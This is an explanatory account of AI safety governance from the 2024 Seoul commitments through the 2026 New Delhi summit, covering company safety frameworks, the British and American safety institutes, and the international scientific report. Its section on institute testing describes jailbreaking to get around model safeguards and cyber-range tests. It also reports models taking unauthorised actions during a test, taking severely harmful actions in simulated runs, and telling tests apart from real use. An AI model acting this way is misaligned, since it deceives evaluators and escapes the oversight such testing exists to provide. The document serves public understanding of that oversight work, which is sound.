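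Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to this one's results. According to the November 2025 update to the governments' scientific report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. So many appeared just before the Paris summit that the deadline very probably made a difference. Publication also let reviewers compare the frameworks and complain when a company ignored its own, as they did with xAI.

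Legislators then used the frameworks. California's act of September 2025 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code is stricter than the Seoul text because it also requires measurable levels of risk. Both rules would have been harder to write if companies had not already shown that they could produce such documents.

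The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for this. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the summit opened, after years of negotiation, and the companies with the best-known frameworks had written them before the summit. In Britain, which had organised the commitments, the government elected in July 2024 promised to regulate frontier AI development, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had not yet done so.

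Critics doubted from the start that companies would keep voluntary commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a POLITICO report from the previous month that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The scientific report's update cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had done best at labelling AI-generated content and worst at protecting their model weights. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories did not meet even the easiest commitment, publishing a document, and faced no penalty.

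The new laws do not entirely solve this problem. Under the Californian act, a company can be fined for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. They also considered the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 less comprehensive than its voluntary policy.

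Still, a law can bind companies that ignored the promise. Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but it signed the European code, which requires it to give officials a framework if it offers a model that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk. Meta published its framework on time and then refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

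## The safety institutes and the international scientific report

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments judge their own models. At Bletchley Park, governments had started two projects that could help them form their own judgments: state institutes that test models, and a scientific report on the risks. Both projects have continued since the British and American leaders who began them left office, though neither country's institute still has "safety" in its name.

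### The first institutes

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. Ian Hogarth remained its chairman, and it recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The American institute began with far fewer resources than the British one. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted about a dozen staff. But most of the leading developers were American, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to models before release. That October, President Biden told the institute to test new frontier models for national security risks and to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests, as TIME reported. The British testers, by contrast, had agreed not to use classified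 material.

Japan set up a similar body in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues describe these three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

### How an institute tests a model

An institute first needs access to the model, which depends on a voluntary agreement with the developer. It usually connects to a model running on the company's computers, on the terms that British officials negotiated in 2023. Sometimes the company provides a version that customers cannot buy. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI did this with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, when both models took unauthorised actions during one of the British institute's tests.

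The testers then measure what the model can do. For cyberattacks, they begin with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a series of steps in the right order.

Testers assess a model's biology skills by asking about harmless viruses. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to design advanced experiments with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one. This is a reasonable test of skill, but it can't show whether the model would refuse a request about the dangerous virus. Testers therefore have to examine the model's safeguards separately, by jailbreaking, which means looking for prompts that get the model to ignore them.

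To test autonomy, they give the model long tasks to complete without help, including software engineering that might speed up AI research. They also test whether the model can manipulate its users.

Finally, the institute reports what it found, but it often withholds the results from the public, citing security and the companies' intellectual property, and does not say whether a company acted on them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the tests have made any model safer.

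A good test result doesn't certify that a model is safe. Irving said the science of testing wasn't strong enough to rule out all risks, and some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies. In early 2025 the institute lacked the equipment, expertise and access to examine a frontier model's weights. Irving said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

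The British institute cannot compel a company to do anything, so a bad test result does not stop a release. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her reply described the government's general policy but did not address developers that refuse a test.

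This dependence on goodwill is the main reason to worry about the institute's impartiality. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their judgement. Irving acknowledged that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and said this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union compared

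The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, also has an AI safety unit and tests models, but it is a regulator too. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, make the company restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

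| | United Kingdom | United States | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million to 2030 at first; about £66 million a year by 2026 | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to set up |
| Staff | Dozens of researchers in 2024 | About a dozen in 2024 | Over 100 in 2025, mostly on other work |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Power to demand it |
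| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, through the Commission |

The early budget figures are hard to compare. TIME wrote that the British institute had around ten times the American one's budget, but Britain's £100 million was meant to last until 2030, while America's $10 million covered one year. A real gap has since opened. The annual figures for 2026 come from a newspaper column, Mint's *AI oversight*, which also reports that the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

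Despite its legal powers, the EU was not the first to get the newest models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, an EU agency separate from the Commission, waited five months for access after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, but received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June to give access, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, the month after the Commission gained its new powers. The law may have helped, but 30 members of the European Parliament had also been pressing for access since May.

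### The network and the new names

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had proposed in Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had backed the idea in Seoul, took part only through the EU.

China was not a member. Several Chinese organisations had formed their own safety network, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it, so it was unclear who could have represented the country.

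The network's purpose is mostly technical. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the model or their methods caused the difference before governments can rely on one another's tests. In an early trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model from Meta and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

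Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI.

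The institute's work changed little when it was renamed. It had been testing AI models for cyberattack and biological weapons risks since it opened. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them, so loss of control remained part of its work. The institute also kept publishing research on political persuasion and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The new name probably helped ministers mainly by making the institute sound less like a regulator and more like part of national defence, at a time when the US government disliked talk of AI safety.

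In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still made voluntary agreements with developers and tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties were to assess AI from rival countries and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. One of its first large publications, that September, was an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

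In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. A minister told MPs the following month that it still had ten members, including the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The British institute also changed departments in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains that the Cabinet Office would also take charge of AI strategy and of getting civil servants to use AI. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, as the taskforce had been in 2023, but it is also in the same department as officials whose job is to promote the technology it tests.

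Parliament had some trouble reaching the institute during the move. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that he had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

### The testing promise in 2024

The Bletchley statement on testing models before release did not settle the details. The *Financial Times* reported that by February 2024 the companies were asking the British institute which tests it planned, how long they would take and what would happen if they revealed a risk.

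In April, executives gave POLITICO practical reasons why most of the leading developers had still not provided access to their models before release. Meta's Nick Clegg did not want companies to go through a separate process in every country, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said such testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. Both were real difficulties, but the companies could have raised them before endorsing the plan.

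The record had improved by the end of the year. According to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people familiar with the Gemini test said it found no significant new risks.

The British and American institutes tested Claude together and found it better than any model they had tested before at software engineering that might speed up AI research. They could also "routinely" get round its safeguards. The institutes published these findings after Anthropic had released the model. The companies had kept the promise in that tests took place before release, but nothing in the public record suggests that a result delayed a launch. All three models came from the companies whose heads had met Sunak in May 2023, although six other companies had also backed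 the Bletchley statement.

### The evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's most widely noticed results concern Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it started a project costing more than $100 million to help secure important programs. A minister later told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to the model before release.

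The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. The improvement was clearest in a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

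If that average covers the same ten attempts, the seven failures averaged only about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's main advance was therefore that it sometimes completed the simulation. Its scores were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might do better. But a real company may have security staff looking for intruders, so success in a simulation does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended network.

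In further results the institute published in May, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones", but the first success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck.

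The institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete by itself, counted in the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Two models are too few to show whether this is a new, faster trend, and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves the question open.

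Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many cyber tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported. The institute's results partly support the first point, since GPT-5.5 did as well on "The Last Ones" in May as Mythos Preview had in April. But this means that two companies had models with such abilities, which is not reassuring. The lack of a catastrophe in the first weeks after release is weak evidence, because attackers need time to prepare and the companies' safeguards may have stopped some of them.

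The evaluation was useful because the evidence no longer came only from a company with a product to sell. Within days, British ministers cited it in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks. Anthropic still decided who got the model.

### The loss and return of access in 2026

Five months later, Anthropic did not give the institute its next version, Mythos 5.1. De Zoete told MPs that, according to the company, no organisation outside the United States had it. That does not fully explain the refusal, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and the institute had still tested it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the institute could not check this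 claim.

In late September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. The request was consistent with the Bletchley statement, which gave the developer's home country the main responsibility for testing.

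In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented the announcement as a reversal by Washington. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In 2023 British officials worried mostly about staying on good terms with the companies. They now also need the American government's consent, and a British law compelling companies to submit to tests would not change that.

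### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report reviews published evidence, so it does not have the same problem of access. Each participating government nominates one member of an advisory panel, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN. Panel members comment on drafts but cannot veto anything. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, works with the independent researchers who write the text, and the British institute provides the secretariat. About 75 experts contributed to the interim report, which appeared just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and about 100 contributed to each of the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026.

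The writers describe the competing views on disputed questions, say what evidence each side has and list what nobody has yet studied. They do not vote or look for a compromise wording. The interim report also printed an objection from Ireland's panel member, who feared that its language would leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did about the risks. This method suits a subject on which serious researchers disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible. But a minister who reads that "some experts" think one thing and others the opposite learns little about which group is larger or has the better argument.

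The editions show how the evidence changed.

| Risk | Interim report, 2024 | First full edition, 2025 | Second edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that models helped more than the internet | New models could write technical plans that experts rated above those of people with doctorates | Several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks | AI could find and exploit some simple weaknesses by itself | Attackers were using AI in real operations; unclear whether attack or defence gained more |
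| Loss of control | Current models lacked the abilities; experts disagreed about later ones | The same, with continued disagreement about likelihood | The same, but with more early signs in laboratory tests |

The judgements on biology and cyberattacks became more worrying each time. The main judgement on loss of control barely changed, although Bengio and his colleagues wrote in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This matters for the institutes too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use.

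The 2025 edition also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The report did not recommend which of these risks governments should take.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Sunak had modelled his proposal on the IPCC. Like the IPCC, the report summarises existing research, uses experts nominated by governments, and leaves policy to politicians.

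The main difference from the IPCC is that governments don't have to approve the AI report's text. Almost every country belongs to the IPCC, and their representatives approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but afterwards a government can't easily dispute findings it has accepted. About 30 countries take part in the AI report. Bengio's team can write more frankly without needing their approval, but governments can more easily ignore the result. Bengio confirmed to journalists that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not back the 2026 edition. The UN has since created a scientific panel with a broader political mandate.

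The evidence also differs. Climate scientists have long series of measurements, most of them public, and IPCC authors attach defined levels of confidence to their findings. Researchers who study frontier AI often rely on papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed, or on tests that developers ran on their own products.

An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. Bengio's team publishes its report about once a year and added two shorter updates in late 2025, but even that may not be fast enough. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and within four months of that cutoff Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no earlier model could finish.

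## Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, twice as many as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but Britain, which had started the series, and the United States did not.

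### The new name and the wider agenda

The hosts of the previous meeting had already left "safety" out of its title, calling it the AI Seoul Summit. France went further and placed safety under trust in AI, one of the five workstreams in its preparations. The other four were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Public-interest AI means data, models and tools for purposes that companies may not find profitable, such as serving speakers of small languages.

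The change had an economic purpose. President Macron wanted AI companies to build in France, where nuclear power could supply their electricity, and complained that Europe was too slow for investors. Euronews (2025) contrasted the summit with those held by Britain and South Korea, and wrote that France had made clear it was open for business. The organisers also wanted to discuss problems that Britain had left to other bodies. In her opening address, Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, said that AI's current environmental trajectory was unsustainable.

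Macron co-chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. India had attended the Bletchley Park summit but not its session on testing. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French official, led the working group on governance. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group looked for points of agreement and tried to map what needed governing, from technical standards to safety frameworks. At the summit, Modi called for access to AI for all, especially in poorer countries.

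Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, was one of the summit's sharpest critics. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that Paris was partly about adapting to politics after Donald Trump's election. That may explain the tone of the event, but the agenda predated the election. The governance group had met for seven months, so it must have started about four months before Americans voted.

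### The statement compared with the Bletchley Declaration

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is somewhat shorter than the Bletchley Declaration and mostly covers different subjects.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named harms | Misuse of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias and loss of privacy | Inequality between countries, concentrated markets, harm to information integrity; effects on jobs and energy use |
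| Loss of control | "Issues of control", with potential for "catastrophic" harm | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to build their own capability | No testing of frontier models; a new public-interest project would support audits |
| Next steps | A research network on frontier safety and a meeting in 2024 | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs, a UN dialogue and scientific panel |

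The word "risks" appears once in the copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), where the governments promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, meaning the reliability of what people read and hear. In the same short paragraph, they commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. Companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris meeting, but the governments did not comment on whether the companies had done so.

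On other subjects, the Paris text is more practical than its predecessor. It announces an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, which no earlier summit had discussed, and a network of observatories to study jobs. But critics found it thin even on the subjects it emphasised. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the reference to information integrity but complained that no concrete measures followed. The statement lists four forthcoming AI conferences but doesn't mention another summit in the series, though France soon confirmed that India would host one.

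The first list of signatories, from 11 February, had 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Macron's office said that day that more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). On 12 February, Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025) put the number of countries at 61. Six of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration were missing from the first list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Some governments signed late, so not all six had necessarily refused.

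China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that China signed the statement, although it had signed nothing in Seoul. The text suited China well because it supported more help for developing countries and a larger role for the UN, both of which Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative had asked for. It also listed the World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, as one of four conferences. The United States did not sign the statement, which asked even less of developers than the Bletchley Declaration had.

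### Vance's speech

Vice-President JD Vance spoke on the second day. University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) calls the speech his first foreign address. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been in the title of the first summit.

He made four main points. The United States would keep its technology the "gold standard" and be other countries' preferred partner. Excessive regulation, he said, could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. And the administration would ensure that AI made workers more productive rather than replacing them.

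Vance spent much of the speech criticizing Europe. He said that the EU's rules on online content made American companies police opinions, and that its privacy law burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He warned that America "cannot and will not" accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

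He also argued that the people who demanded regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had an advantage in the market, so when a huge company asked for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Jeremy Howard had made a similar case against licences in 2023. That is a fair question to ask of any company, but the answer does not settle whether the danger is real. The argument also fitted the companies in Paris poorly. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that the biggest risk was missing out, while the strongest call for government enforcement came from Anthropic, a much smaller firm.

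On security, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American models and chips from theft. He told other governments that working with such regimes "never pays off". Most listeners took this to mean China, whose vice-premier was also at the summit. Near the end he conceded that not every safety concern should be dismissed. But he focused on the older American worry about what rivals would do with AI, and said almost nothing about what American models might do themselves.

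*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European caution. In his closing address, Macron agreed with Vance that there should be less red tape, but said that people needed regulation in order to trust AI. DW reported that Vance had already left.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

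The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but there is some indirect evidence of them. During the summit, *The Times* reported that American officials had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The published text omits existential risk but refers repeatedly to the other two, so if the report was right, France met only one of the American conditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who relays the report in his RUSI commentary, adds that many people also blamed the statement's language about diversity and inclusion.

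The same report raises the possibility that American pressure kept extreme risks out of the statement. The published record does not show whether it did. France had little wish to discuss these risks anyway, and a draft that leaked before the report appeared already mentioned the aims of Bletchley Park only in passing.

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street insisted that the decision was about Britain's own interest and not about the United States (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*). Five months later, the minister for gambling and heritage repeated the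 explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

Britain's explanation for not signing fits the statement, which does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It is less clear why these omissions justified refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with, and British officials had been content with a vague declaration when Britain hosted its own summit.

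Many people suspected that Britain refused to sign because it wanted to please the new administration in Washington and avoid tariffs. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* treats the refusal as the start of a turn away from safety and towards American priorities, and Britain did rename its AI Safety Institute three days after the summit. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions whether this fully explains the refusal and looks for causes in domestic policy, including the government's view of AI as a source of growth. These motives are compatible, since a government with its own objections to the text would have found it easier to refuse once the Americans had. But the two countries' stated positions were far apart, since Britain wanted more detail on global governance and Vance wanted less regulation.

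### The case against the summit and the case for it

Safety researchers had expected Paris to continue the work of Bletchley Park. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, speakers presented new security threats and company safety frameworks at events that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city. The *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks earlier, was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also describes side events on loss of control and says that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

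Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He thought AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on AI's security risks and on its disruption of the economy. He argued that governments should require companies to be open about their safety plans and help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

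Amodei was asking for rules that would bind his own company, which counts in his favour, though they would also have bound his competitors. His first demand, which included tighter control of the chip supply, would have been hard to meet at a summit that China attended, because no Chinese government would sign a text with that aim.

The hosts and their supporters thought that the earlier summits had left out too many issues and too many countries. The UN secretary-general told the meeting that power over AI sat "in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were "left out in the cold", according to the United Nations. A government whose citizens may lose jobs to AI, or whose power grid must supply a data centre, has an interest in AI even if no company in the country can train a frontier model. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller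 and Spielkamp had doubts about the summit but thought it had permanently put AI's sustainability on the international agenda.

The wider membership and new subjects were real gains, but they do not explain why the statement leaves out dangerous capabilities, because the Bletchley Declaration had covered both bias and biotechnology in a text only a few hundred words longer. Discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who might have been expected to complain only about the neglect of extreme risks. The summit gave most prominence to investment and growth, which gave people worried about either kind of harm reason to be disappointed.

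He did not want the next host to restore the old agenda alongside the new one. He thought a single meeting on extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all three. He preferred a separate process on the security of the most advanced models, which the Americans might accept because it would not require broad regulation. This would address the complaint about neglected subjects but not the complaint about neglected countries, because he expected Britain and the United States to begin the work and bring in other advanced allies later.

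### The investments and new bodies

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The United Arab Emirates was to supply €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus and the Canadian investor Brookfield another €20 billion, together around half of the total. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The EU figure included €150 billion that a group of companies and investors had already promised, and it cannot simply be added to the French one.

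These pledges were spread over several years, and progress has been slower than the announcements suggested. In May 2025 an Emirati fund and its partners, including Mistral and Nvidia, presented plans for a campus near Paris, with construction due to start in the second half of 2026 and operations in 2028. By June the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories, many more than it meant to support.

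The smaller projects were easier to start. The IEA opened its energy observatory in April 2025, on the date its director had given in Paris, according to Climate Action. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) records that France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the governance dialogue in August 2025, though governments had agreed on both before Paris, in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact.

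Nine governments, several philanthropies and some companies backed a new foundation, Current AI, which funds open data and tools for public-interest AI. It started with $400 million, less than 0.5% of the private investment that Macron had announced for France.

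## New Delhi, February 2026, and the months after it

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, a day longer than planned because of the crowds at the exhibition. Governments agreed to a declaration with very little in it about dangerous AI. By the end of the year, and independently of the summits, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, and six American companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

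### The summit and its signatories

More than 500,000 people visited, according to Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations to sign New Delhi AI* (2026), though most presumably came for the exhibition, which had over 300 exhibitors. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part. More than 20 heads of state or government came, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

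India chose the motto "People, Planet and Progress" and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered economic growth, access to computing and data, social inclusion, skills, science, and energy efficiency. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening an agenda that the three earlier hosts had centred on frontier risks and guardrails. That description of the earlier summits fits Bletchley Park and partly fits Seoul, but France had already made safety a minor part of the programme in 2025, and India did the same.

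The declaration's early endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations, as India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Several newspapers had reported them as 88 countries. More governments joined over the following days. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU by 26 February, and Vikaspedia's *new delhi declaration on ai impact* (2026) gives a total of 91 countries and organisations.

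For the first time since Bletchley Park, the United States, Britain and China all put their names to the same summit text.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
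| Total at first | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations |

Russia, which had not taken part at Bletchley Park, signed as well.

The United States signed the declaration but still opposed international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and the United States had just declined to back the 2026 edition of the scientific report. Washington had little to object to in the declaration, in which governments described the summit's main projects as voluntary, promised to respect national sovereignty, and endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" on security.

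Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, complaining that the text did too little on national security. On security, the governments in New Delhi agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If that was enough for Britain in 2026, security was probably not its only reason for refusing in 2025. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits the suspicion that it was following Washington, though two cases are weak evidence.

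### What the declaration offers on safety

The declaration's passage on security, "Secure and Trusted AI", is two short paragraphs long in the text printed in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026). It does not use the word "safety" or mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The governments call secure and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and so treat security mostly as something that helps people adopt the technology. The American commission on AI reasoned in much the same way about the Pentagon's systems in 2021.

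The one practical item is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. It could help governments that cannot afford a safety institute. A regulator in Kenya or Nepal, for example, could use it to check whether a chatbot gives sensible medical advice in a local language. But it does not give anyone access to unreleased models, which the British institute has had to negotiate for since 2023.

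Vaishnaw told reporters that "safety and trust are at the centre", according to the Financial Express article *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. That overstates their place in the declaration, which has trust as one of seven headings and contains no promise about testing frontier models. Some leading companies made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These are worthwhile, but they don't continue what the companies promised in Seoul about severe risks.

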